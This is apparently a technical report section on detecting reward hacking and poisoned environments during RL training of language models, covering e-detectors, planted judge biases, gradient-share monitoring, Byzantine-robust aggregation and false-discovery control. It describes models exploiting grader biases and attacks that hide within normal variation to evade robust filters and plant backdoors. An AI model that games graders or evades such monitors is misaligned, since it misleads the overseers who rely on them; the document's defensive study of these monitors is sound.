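Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors for cases where the distribution of normal data isn't known exactly. An e-detector is a running score whose average value when monitoring stops, if nothing has changed, is at most the average number of observations so far, whatever the stopping rule. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the simplest example. If an alarm is raised when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$ observations. The observations need not be independent or identically distributed.

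The practical requirement is the one that made the forecast repair work. Each multiplier $L_n$ must average at most 1, given everything that came before, whenever the data are normal. This makes it easy to handle graders that give partial credit. For rewards $x_n$ between 0 and 1 and a normal mean of at most 0.2, the monitor can use

$$L_n = 1 + 1.25\,(x_n - 0.2)$$

which equals 2 for full marks and 0.75 for none, exactly as in the pass/fail test. The guarantee then holds for any distribution of partial scores whose mean, given the past, stays at or below 0.2.

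E-detectors also help when the size of the change is unknown. The developer can run several, tuned to rises to 25%, 30%, 40% and 60%, and average their scores, because an average of e-detectors is still an e-detector. Taking the highest score generally breaks the guarantee. With four equally weighted detectors, the one tuned closest to the actual rise has to reach four times the usual score, which adds only about 13 rollouts for a rise to 40%.

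Shin and colleagues also describe detectors that need no forecast because they compare two streams of data that are alike until the change, though the streams may drift together. For an environment and a matched peer, the monitor can pair one rollout from each and ignore pairs in which both pass or both fail. If the pass rates are equal, each side is equally likely to be the one that passed in the remaining pairs, whatever the shared pass rate is. A multiplier of 1.45 when only the target passes and 0.55 when only the peer does then averages 1. If the target rises to 40% while the peer stays at 20%, reaching an alarm threshold of one million takes about 290 pairs. The test needs more than twice as many rollouts from the target as CUSUM with a perfect forecast, but the shared curve can take any shape. Peers with different pass rates can also work if the ratio of their odds of passing normally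 stays constant.

Shin and colleagues illustrated their method with the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team over eight seasons. They fitted no model to the margins and assumed only that none exceeded 80 points. They defined normal as an average margin of −1 or worse and required the detector to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to streams in which the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class.

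The guarantee covers only statistical false alarms, which are alarms raised when nothing has departed from the definition of normal. If an environment's pass rate jumps because the model has learned a new skill, the pass rate really has departed from its forecast. The e-detector correctly reports a change, even though the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

### Planted biases in a language-model judge

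*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence on when hacking starts. The researchers built CHERRL, a training setup in which a language model judge scores answers against a written marking scheme. They gave this judge a known weakness by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge found a particular feature in the answer. The feature was a favoured word or phrase, a fixed three-part format, a friendly closing or a passage of self-praise. They recorded the score without the bonus separately, so they could see when the reward stopped tracking the quality of the answers.

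Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters by GRPO on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions, with one planted bias per run. Six of the eight runs led to hacking. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the planted feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

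| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of hacking | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closing | Step 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions | Favoured phrase | Step 91 | 91–95 |
| Instruction following | Favoured word | Step 116 | 115–161 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | Step 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | 460–466 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 478–492 |

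The model tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already appeared often in good answers. Self-praise was more common in bad answers early in training, so the model took much longer to exploit the bias towards it. Hacking also began earlier with a larger bonus. For the favoured phrase in health answers, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

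Once the model had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. In the same health run with a bonus of 0.5, the share of high-scoring answers with the phrase rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The exception was the three-part format, whose share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% because the model had trouble producing it even when asked to.

The timing and speed of a climb in reward aren't enough to distinguish a hack from legitimate learning. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on valid programming tasks, reward climbed suddenly after about 200 steps in one case and about 450 in another, both within the range of the hacks here. A monitor that ignored the first few hundred steps because rewards normally climb then would have missed the start of at least three of the six hacks.

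### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues also tested ways to find the start of hacking from training logs. Their detection agent is a language model with tools for opening the log at any step, counting patterns and running its own analysis code. It had access to the prompts, answers, marking schemes and total scores, but not the separate bonus. In successful runs, it compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured how common the suspected trick was at several steps, and narrowed down the step at which its use began to rise sharply.

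The better version of the agent found all six hacks, with a total error of 120 steps. Of these, 82 came from the three-part format, where the agent chose step 383 and the reference was step 301. Step 383 was still within the range that different thresholds gave. General coding agents built on several models also found every hack, but with total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

Simpler monitors did much worse. They used a language model to judge three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and did not look for trends across steps. They raised no alarm in any of the three health runs, even when they could see the scores. This result is weak evidence about reward curves, because 48 scores are far too few to reveal one. Wang and colleagues did not include CUSUM or any other statistical change detector in the comparison, so it is unknown whether one would have found the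 six hacks. Such a detector would have been monitoring a reward that was already rising before the hack as the model learned.

The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for clean runs. All six test runs contained hacking, and Wang and colleagues did not run the detectors on the two runs in which the model never found the planted bias, though the appendices show their training curves. The closest available evidence is how often detectors placed the start of hacking far too early. One simple monitor flagged the instruction-following run with self-praise at step 332, 146 steps before the reference start, and a coding agent flagged the self-praise health run 302 steps early because answers were getting longer. Some early alarms may have picked up a faint version of the hack, but others look like false alarms triggered by ordinary changes in style.

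The agent also worked on complete, saved logs, which makes the problem easier. A monitor in a live run cannot compare early answers with ones the model has yet to produce, so the 120 steps measure how well the agent dated past hacks, not how soon it would have raised an alarm. At about five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough to use for investigating an environment that a statistical test has already flagged.

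### Rewriting answers to test the grader

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, test whether a high score comes from an answer's content or its formatting. They write several versions of an answer that change only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and several that keep the format but change the wording or content. The judge then scores every version. If the score falls a lot when only the format changes, but much less when the content changes, the model has probably learned to exploit the judge's bias toward certain formats.

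The full detector combines this test with two others, one that tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings and one that checks the model's reasoning. On 1,200 examples that people had labelled, Akter and colleagues report 74.2% precision (the share of alarms that were right) and 78.6% recall (the share of cases caught). The detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of honest examples. Each run had ten checkpoints, and the warning came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

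The headline figures are probably a little too high. They are identical to the results for one task with one judge, and the detector did worse on every other combination of task and judge. Elsewhere the paper reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full detector on all 1,200 examples, which matches the average of the results for each combination. About 17% of the examples involved cheating. If only 1% did, roughly one alarm in nine would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

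The rewriting test misses most exploits that don't depend on format. On its own, it caught between 11% and 18% of confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations. The full detector caught 71% to 75% of them, mainly through the comparison with human ratings. The rewriting test therefore suits environments that use a language-model judge and that a reward-curve monitor has already flagged. It is of little use for coding tasks graded by running tests, since formatting doesn't affect whether a program passes.

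### Simple stopping rules

*EvalStop* uses a much simpler rule than CUSUM. It stops a training job after the model's score on a separate evaluation declines a fixed number of times in a row, keeps the best saved version of the model and frees the hardware for other jobs. Because the evaluation is separate from the reward, the rule can detect hacks that raise the reward while real performance falls. The paper reports 98% precision, 99% recall and false alarms on 1.5% of healthy runs, all in simulation. Precision remained at least 91% when the simulated evaluation scores had noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.05.

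Real evaluation scores may be less regular. If a model has stopped improving and its scores vary only by chance, any four consecutive scores have a one in 24 chance of forming three declines in a row. A long run that has levelled off would contain many such sets of four, and any of them could trigger the rule by chance.

The open-source monitoring tool rlwatch applies a fixed rule to the average reward of the whole run. According to its documentation page, *Reward mean drift*, the tool ignores the first 50 steps, then issues a warning if the average has moved in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. According to the same page, a steady rise may be reward hacking or legitimate learning, the detector can't distinguish the two, and the user should read the model's outputs.

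On an unsmoothed curve, the rule would almost never warn of even a 50-point rise over 50 steps, because noise would keep the rise from looking steady. With 256 independent rollouts per step and a pass rate near 50%, chance alone moves the average by about 4.4 points from one step to the next. If the true pass rate rose by one point at every step, the measured average would still fall about 41% of the time. CUSUM would detect a far smaller change within a few steps.

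## Monitoring each environment's share of the gradient

A reward curve shows how often the grader accepts the model's answers, but not what the model learns from them. Pass rates in two coding environments can both climb from 30% to 60% while one teaches careful debugging and the other teaches the model to switch off a security check. The gradient holds more information because it has one number per model weight, giving the direction in which a training step is about to move that weight. Each rollout adds to the gradient, so a developer can work out how much of it came from each environment.

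### Norm, share and direction

Suppose a batch contains $N$ rollouts, and rollout $i$ has prompt $x_i$, response $y_i$ and advantage $A_i$. The contribution of environment $e$ is

$$g_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in e} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The last factor is the change in the weights $\theta$ that most quickly makes response $y_i$ more probable. The contributions of all environments add up to the full gradient $g$. Three numbers summarise each one:

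$$\text{norm} = \|g_e\| \qquad \text{share} = \frac{g_e \cdot g}{\|g\|^2} \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{g_e \cdot (g - g_e)}{\|g_e\|\,\|g - g_e\|}$$

The norm of an environment's gradient measures how strongly that environment pushes on the model. An environment may be changing the model at every step even if its pass rate stays at 50% for 500 steps, because half its rollouts pass and half fail.

An environment's share of the gradient is how much of the step comes from it. Shares add up to 1, and a supplier's share is the sum of its environments' shares. If a supplier provides 2% of the rollouts but 30% of the update, its graders are worth checking even when its reward curves look normal. A negative share means the environment's gradient opposes the overall step.

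The cosine compares the direction of an environment's gradient with that of all the others combined. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A poisoned environment could have the same reward curve as its peers while its gradient pushes the model towards behaviour that none of them trains.

For a small example, imagine a model with only two weights and five environments.

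| Environment | Contribution | Norm | Share | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 14% | 0.96 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 15% | 0.67 |
| C | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 19% | 0.89 |
| D | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 20% | 0.62 |
| E | (0, 8) | 8.0 | 33% | 0.16 |

E stands out on all three measures. It also makes B and D look odd, because the total they are compared with includes E. Without E in the total, their cosines rise to 0.98 and 0.97. This is the masking problem again, and comparing each environment with a set of carefully checked ones would avoid it.

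These measures can't show whether the grader accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record can't reveal this, even if it includes every gradient. Most training programs also pass the gradient through an optimiser that rescales each weight's change according to its history, so a 30% share of the gradient need not be a 30% share of the change in the model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which traces a reinforcement learner's behaviour to individual training records, leaves methods designed for such optimisers to future work.

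### Large gradients from honest tasks

Monitoring the norm has a serious false-alarm problem, because honest tasks can have very different norms. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on several honest tasks at once, sampled equally often. In a mixture of code, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared norm for code was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared norm for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others. At that ratio, if the three contributions were at right angles and the other two had equal norms, arithmetic's share of the update would be $33/35$, or 94%.

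The large gradients did not reflect faster learning. Code had the largest gradient but one of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic improved least of the three mathematics datasets in the second half of training. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the size of the advantages, the training reward, or the lengths of prompts and responses explained the differences between tasks. None did, although gradients grew with the advantages within a task. It is therefore more informative to compare an environment's gradient norm with its own past values or with the norms of very similar environments.

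Noise also makes these values misleading for environments with few rollouts. Suppose the random part of a single rollout's gradient is ten times as long as the part that all the environment's rollouts share. Averaged over $k$ independent rollouts, the measured norm is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + 100/k}$, and the cosine with any fixed direction shrinks by the same factor. With 8 rollouts the factor is 3.7, so a true cosine of 1 appears as 0.27. With 800 rollouts it appears as 0.94. A normal environment with few rollouts will therefore tend to look anomalous, with a large norm and a small cosine.

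A developer can reduce this bias by splitting the environment's prompts into two random halves and taking the dot product of their average gradients. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it cancels on average and leaves the squared length of the part the two gradients share. The estimate is still imprecise when there are few prompts.

### The cost of separating the contributions

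A training step runs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient of the whole batch. Running a separate pass for each environment takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but small environments leave the hardware partly idle, and the separate gradients take a lot of space to store. At four bytes per parameter, one gradient of a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 6 gigabytes, so 100 environments need 600 gigabytes per step.

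Random projection reduces the storage. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) uses a method called CountSketch to test whether gradients can reveal which rollouts taught a behaviour. CountSketch randomly assigns each weight a sign and one of 65,536 buckets, then adds up the signed gradient values in each bucket. The sketches of 100 environments take about 26 megabytes. Dot products between sketches approximate those between the full gradients, and the error in the cosine is roughly one over the square root of the number of buckets, or 0.004. With only 128 buckets the error would be about 0.09, which Nautiyal found to be comparable to the signal. Adding the sketches of a supplier's environments gives the supplier's sketch.

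Another approximation uses only some layers of the network. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) introduced GRIFT, a reward hacking detector, in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. GRIFT picks the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, attaches small trainable matrices to them, computes gradients for those matrices alone, and projects the result to a short vector. Using only the selected layers made the method 3.6 times faster than using all parameters and improved detection.

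A monitor can miss a poison if it tracks the wrong weights. An early version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered about 43 words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary table and left out the one that mattered, so the results were worthless. A developer who monitors only a few layers to save money could miss a poison that acts mainly through the others.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

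Research on distributed training has studied how to combine gradients when some may be malicious. In this setting, many machines compute gradients on their own data and a central server averages them. A machine that may send anything, through a fault or by design, is called Byzantine. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) showed that a single Byzantine machine can set the average to any vector, because the gradient it sends can cancel out all the others and add that vector.

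Picking the vector closest to all the others doesn't solve the problem. One bad machine can send a vector so distant that it drags the centre of the group away, and an accomplice can then send the new centre. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to ignore distant vectors. With $n$ machines, of which at most $f$ are bad, the server follows three steps:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
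2. For each vector, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest others.
3. It uses the vector with the smallest total and discards the rest.

In the example above, with $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, each vector's total covers its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 2 for B and C, 3 for A and D, and 111 for E. Krum breaks ties by taking the contributor listed first, so it selects B and updates the model with (3, 0).

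*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. In the example, the values are 0, 2, 3, 3 and 4 for the first weight and 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 for the second, so the result is (3, 1). The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 2, 3 and 3 for the first weight and 0, 1 and 1 for the second.

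| Rule | Result in the example | Bad contributors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (2.4, 2.0) | None |
| Krum | (3, 0) | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$, or 8 of 20 |
| Median | (3, 1) | Fewer than half, or 9 of 20 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.67, 0.67) | No more than the share dropped at each end, which must be below half |

The average of the four environments other than E is (3, 0.5). All three robust rules come closer to it than the plain average does.

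For the median and the trimmed mean, the limits in the last column follow from counting. If honest machines are the majority, the median lies within the range of honest values. If the server drops at least as many values at each end as there are bad machines, every value it keeps is also within that range.

Krum's guarantee also requires honest gradients to be close to the true gradient. With five machines, one of them bad, their typical distance from it must be below 24% of its length. With 20 machines, four of them bad, the limit is 10%. A to D typically differ from their average by about a third of its length, so the guarantee does not cover even this simple example, although Krum happened to choose well.

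Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of contributors, which is practical for a few hundred sketches but would be harder for thousands of environments. The median and the trimmed mean take little computation, but their worst-case error can grow with the square root of the number of weights, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a billion weights, that is a factor of about 32,000. Actual errors may be far smaller, and the median often beats Krum in experiments.

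Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring vectors, is robust. It previously had no theoretical guarantee. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) proposes a rule that learns how much to trust each participant's update from relationships among groups of updates. The rule suppressed malicious participants in the fine-tuning of language models, but for text classification rather than RL.

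### When honest contributors differ

A supplier has less control over the gradient than a Byzantine machine in distributed training, which can send any vector. The developer's own computers calculate the gradient, and the supplier can influence it only through prompts, tools and graders.

The other difference is more damaging. Krum's proof assumes that honest machines draw from the same data, so their gradients scatter around one true value. Honest environments have no common true value because they are supposed to teach different things. Suppose a developer has 90 coding environments and 10 that teach contract drafting, and some weights matter only for contracts. For those weights, the 90 coding contributions are close to zero. The median is then also close to zero, and a trimmed mean that drops 10% at each end removes all ten useful values if they have the same sign. The model would learn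 almost nothing about contracts. E in the numerical example could equally be a poisoned environment or the only one that teaches a rare skill.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, demonstrated the problem without any attackers. They trained a small network on 20 machines to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and in one version of the experiment different machines held different digits. They then balanced the digits and used 25 machines, five of which just copied one honest machine.

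| Rule | Machines with similar data | Different data, no attackers | Different data, five copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the failures in the third column to the network learning only the two or three most common digits. The copiers did even more harm, although each sent an honest gradient, because they made one machine's data look like the consensus. Several suppliers selling near-copies of one environment could distort the comparison by accident, much as a single large supplier can dominate a peer group.

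Centred clipping did well because it doesn't discard any contributor's vector. If a vector is too far from a running estimate of the average, the method moves it back to a maximum distance chosen by the developer, so an unusual contributor keeps a limited influence. While a person investigates an unusual environment, capping its influence this way would be safer than removing it automatically.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can solve the problem completely, because the server has no way to distinguish an attacker's gradient from that of an honest machine with unusual data. If a fraction $\delta$ of the machines is bad and honest gradients typically differ from their average by $\zeta$, then in the worst case the squared length of the remaining gradient stays at least on the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training lasts. The bound weakens if a single model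 can fit every honest machine's data, because honest gradients then all shrink towards zero and an attacker stands out late in training. Gradients from mastered environments also shrink, but a new or difficult environment would stand out as much as an attacker.

Their partial remedy is bucketing. The server randomly sorts the contributors into groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual contributions. With groups of two, the median's accuracy in the test without attackers rose from 80.4% to 95.6%. However, one bad member contaminates its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of $s$ can multiply the bad share by $s$, and that some random groupings may not reduce the differences at all. Bucketing is also awkward for monitoring, because an unusual group average does not identify the environment responsible.

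### Damage within the normal range

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many weights, all within the normal variation between honest machines, could get past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. With 20% of the machines corrupted, the attack cut a network's accuracy on a set of small photographs by 50%. In other tests it planted a backdoor without reducing accuracy on normal images. The attackers could estimate the normal range well enough from their own machines, without seeing anyone else's data.

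The attack works because consistent shifts accumulate faster than independent noise. Suppose that 5 of 25 contributors shift one weight's gradient by one standard deviation in the same direction at every step. The average moves by 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of its ordinary noise, so no single step reveals the attack. Over 100 steps, the shifts add up to 20 standard deviations, while the noise grows to only 2.

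The same arithmetic suggests a defence, which is to add up each environment's contribution over many steps before comparing it with others. Karimireddy and colleagues have each machine send a running average of its gradients for this reason. Averaging reduces random variation but leaves the lasting differences between honest contributors. A patient poisoner can hide among those differences, so their method still needs bucketing or clipping.

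### Evidence from language models

Some developers spread GRPO over computers that belong to different parties. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a version in which participants exchange written answers and each computes its own gradients. Krum and similar filters do not directly apply, because there are no outside gradients to filter. One malicious participant in four submitted answers that earned full reward but also contained unwanted content, such as an inserted phrase, false arithmetic or an untrusted code library. The honest models picked up the phrase in almost all their answers within about 40 updates, the false arithmetic in about 90% and the library in just over half. GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so rewarding a correct solution also reinforces its unwanted parts, and this applies equally to purchased environments.

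Blagoev and colleagues rejected a filter for unusual rewards because, early in training, the rare answers with high rewards are the ones the model most needs to learn from. They tested two other defences. Both stopped the phrase and the library, but neither stopped correct answers that were needlessly long. The first checks that every word was among the 50 most probable choices of the shared model. It did not stop the false arithmetic, and it would be useless against a poisoned environment, where the developer's own model writes all the answers. The second has another language model judge each answer and sets the reward to zero if the answer seems malicious. With this defence, the honest models later unlearned the false arithmetic, but the judge also rejected about a quarter of good solutions.

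Gradients can help find reward hacking in individual rollouts. GRIFT sorts the gradient vectors of rollouts into two clusters, and a reviewer labels each cluster after reading 16 examples. In the published tests, the reviewers were strong language models. GRIFT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 80% on both programming and logic questions, while a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10% on programming and 40% on logic. On mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking early but became less accurate once more than 90% of rollouts were hacks, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. Gradient length alone did not separate hacks from honest answers.

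*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting gradients to directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking. The method needs a clean reference, and an honest environment that teaches something absent from that reference might also appear to have drifted.

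Nautiyal's experiment comes closest to testing gradients against a deliberate poison. He planted a link between a nonsense word in the prompt and another in the reply, first with ten supervised examples and then with a reward bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing an equal number of other rollouts had no effect. The boosted rollouts therefore caused part of the behaviour, so a good method should find them.

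Ranking training steps by gradient size alone found the boosted rollouts 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. In two of three runs, this matched or beat methods that searched for the planted behaviour itself. The apparent success came almost entirely from separating steps that trained the model from steps that did not. A group whose rewards are all equal produces no gradient, and the bonus made rewards differ within groups. Among the early steps that did train the model, every method performed about as well as chance.

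Nautiyal then compared individual rollouts, using freshly generated answers from a saved model. He corrected for the probability the model assigned to each answer and measured how often a method ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it, where 50% is guessing. Direction scored 49%, 62% and 63% in the three runs, and size scored 73%, 52% and 74%. On a new sample of answers from the second model, direction's score fell from 62% to 53%. The gradient of the planted word alone gave a consistent signal in all three runs, but using it required knowing which word to look for, information an environment monitor would not have.

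*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also scores individual attempts, estimating each one's influence so that the training program can drop harmful ones before it updates the model. There appears to be no published test of per-environment gradient monitoring against poisoned environments. Such a test would need to include unpoisoned environments that teach rare skills, since those are the most likely to cause false alarms. It would also need to repeat each training run several times, since Nautiyal's results changed between runs with identical settings. It should also check whether gradient monitoring detects anything that reward curves, which take much less computation, miss.

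## False alarms across thousands of environments and pooling by supplier

Tests on reward curves and tests on gradients both give each environment a score, and the developer has to decide how extreme a score must be to justify an alarm. Suppose the developer trains on 10,000 environments, 5 of them poisoned, with a test that flags 80% of poisoned environments (its power) and 0.1% of honest ones. The test will produce about 4 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 29% of the alarms will be correct.

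People could investigate all fourteen, but these figures are for a single check, and a monitor checks repeatedly during training. Over 20 checks, each on fresh rollouts, an honest environment has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm. The total rises to about 200 false alarms, with at most 5 poisoned environments to find. If each check reuses all the earlier rollouts, the results are correlated and the total is roughly 75. A sequential test such as CUSUM accounts for repeated checks of one environment but not for the number of environments. With a threshold that permits one false alarm per million rollouts, 10,000 environments with 2,000 rollouts each could still produce about 20 false alarms.

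The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the developer would flag an environment only if an unpoisoned one had less than a 0.0005% chance of scoring as high. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of flagging a poisoned environment falls from 80% to about 31%, so the test would find one or two of the five.

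Searches for rare events can produce long lists of false alarms, as happened when Anthropic looked for more cases like its four cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else of similar severity. This was about one relevant run per 1.3 million flagged transcripts. The scan cut the number of transcripts to review by 98%, but the remainder was still too many for people to review without automation.

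### Limiting the share of false alarms

A developer who can investigate 50 alarms may not mind if 5 are false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms instead of the chance of any false alarm. If $R$ is the number of alarms and $V$ is the number of false ones, the false discovery rate is the average of $V/R$, with $V/R$ counted as zero when there are no alarms.

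Their procedure starts from a p-value for each test, which is the probability that an honest environment would score at least as high by chance. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a target rate $q$, and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

The procedure flags that environment and every one ranked above it.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated this with 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The table lists the nine p-values below 0.05, with limits for a target of 5%.

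| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |

The fourth result is the last within its limit, so the procedure accepts four. Testing each comparison separately at 5% would accept all nine. Bonferroni would accept three, leaving out the fourth, the drop in deaths.

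The limits adapt to the number of faults. In the example with 5 poisoned environments in 10,000, a monitor with a target false discovery rate of 10% raises two or three alarms. Nearly all of them are correct, but it finds only about two of the five. If another 1,000 environments had ordinary faults that shifted their scores just as far, the monitor would flag about 1,040 environments, of which about 90 would have no fault. It would probably catch all five poisoned environments, but they would be mixed in with nearly 950 that have bugs or reward hacks. The procedure counts any real departure from the null model as a correct alarm, so a false discovery rate of 10% doesn't show how many alarms come from poisoning.

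### Deciding as environments arrive

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but developers add environments throughout a run and may have to decide on one batch before the next arrives. Methods for online control of the false discovery rate handle this by setting each test's threshold before its result is known. *PAPRIKA* (2020), a paper on keeping the tested data private, describes the usual scheme as a budget that each test draws on and each alarm partly refills.

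If the threshold for test $j$ is $\alpha_j$, a normal environment causes a false alarm with probability $\alpha_j$. The expected number of false alarms is therefore at most the sum of all the thresholds so far. To aim for no more than 10% of alarms being false, the monitor keeps that sum to at most 10% of the number of alarms so far, counting zero alarms as one. Before the first alarm, the thresholds can therefore add up to at most 0.1, which is 0.00001 each if spread evenly over 10,000 environments. After three alarms, the sum can reach 0.3.

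The method LORD, short for "level based on recent discovery", sets higher thresholds just after an alarm and lowers them until the next one. *SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a version that uses the budget more slowly. It sets a cut-off for p-values, such as 0.5. A p-value below the cut-off uses none of the budget, and one above it uses twice the test's threshold. Environments without faults fall on each side about half the time, so on average they use as much of the budget as under LORD, while faulty ones usually have small p-values and use none. The budget therefore lasts only about 11% longer if one environment in ten is faulty, but twice as long if half are.

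Because alarms refill the budget, 50 correct alarms on one supplier's obviously broken environments loosen the thresholds for the next supplier. Most of the alarms against that next supplier can then be false while the overall share of false alarms stays below 10%. After a long period without alarms, the thresholds are very strict, and the monitor may miss a poisoned environment that it would have caught earlier.

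### Environments that move together

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Environments in one training run aren't independent, because a new skill can raise scores in hundreds of them at once.

If the scores of any two honest environments have a correlation of 0.3, a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate still produces 10 false alarms per check on average, but they come in bursts. At least half of all checks would produce only about one, and roughly one in 44 would produce 86 or more. Later research showed that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence, where a high score in one honest environment makes high scores elsewhere more likely. However, the guarantee only covers the average over many checks, so it is little help to a reviewer facing a burst of false alarms.

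Peer comparison can create the opposite dependence, because a rise in some environments lowers the relative scores of the others in their group. The guarantee may then no longer hold. The standard correction for any kind of dependence divides every limit by $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m$. This divisor is about 9.8 for 10,000 environments, so the correction greatly reduces power.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid the correction by using e-values. An e-value is a score that can't be negative and averages at most 1 for an honest environment. The running product of an e-detector's multipliers is an e-value whenever the monitor stops. An e-detector's own score becomes an e-value if the developer divides it by the maximum number of rollouts the monitor will observe.

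The e-value procedure, e-BH, sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate. It flags the top $k$ environments. With 10,000 environments and a target of 10%, the limits for the first four are 100,000, 50,000, 33,333 and 25,000. If the highest e-values are 400,000, 60,000, 35,000, 22,000 and 3,000, the procedure flags three environments.

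The proof takes a few lines. If the procedure flags $R$ environments, each of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha e/K$. The share of false alarms is $1/R$ added up over the honest environments on the list, which gives

$$\frac{V}{R} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{honest}} e_k$$

Each honest e-value averages at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the right-hand side averages at most $\alpha$. This holds however the environments are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

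Wang and Ramdas give the example of a researcher who wants to know which of many traders have skill. The traders' results are hard to model because they all depend on the same market, but each trader's e-value is easy to compute. It is the product of the trader's monthly ratios of payoff to investment, and it averages at most 1 if the trader has no skill.

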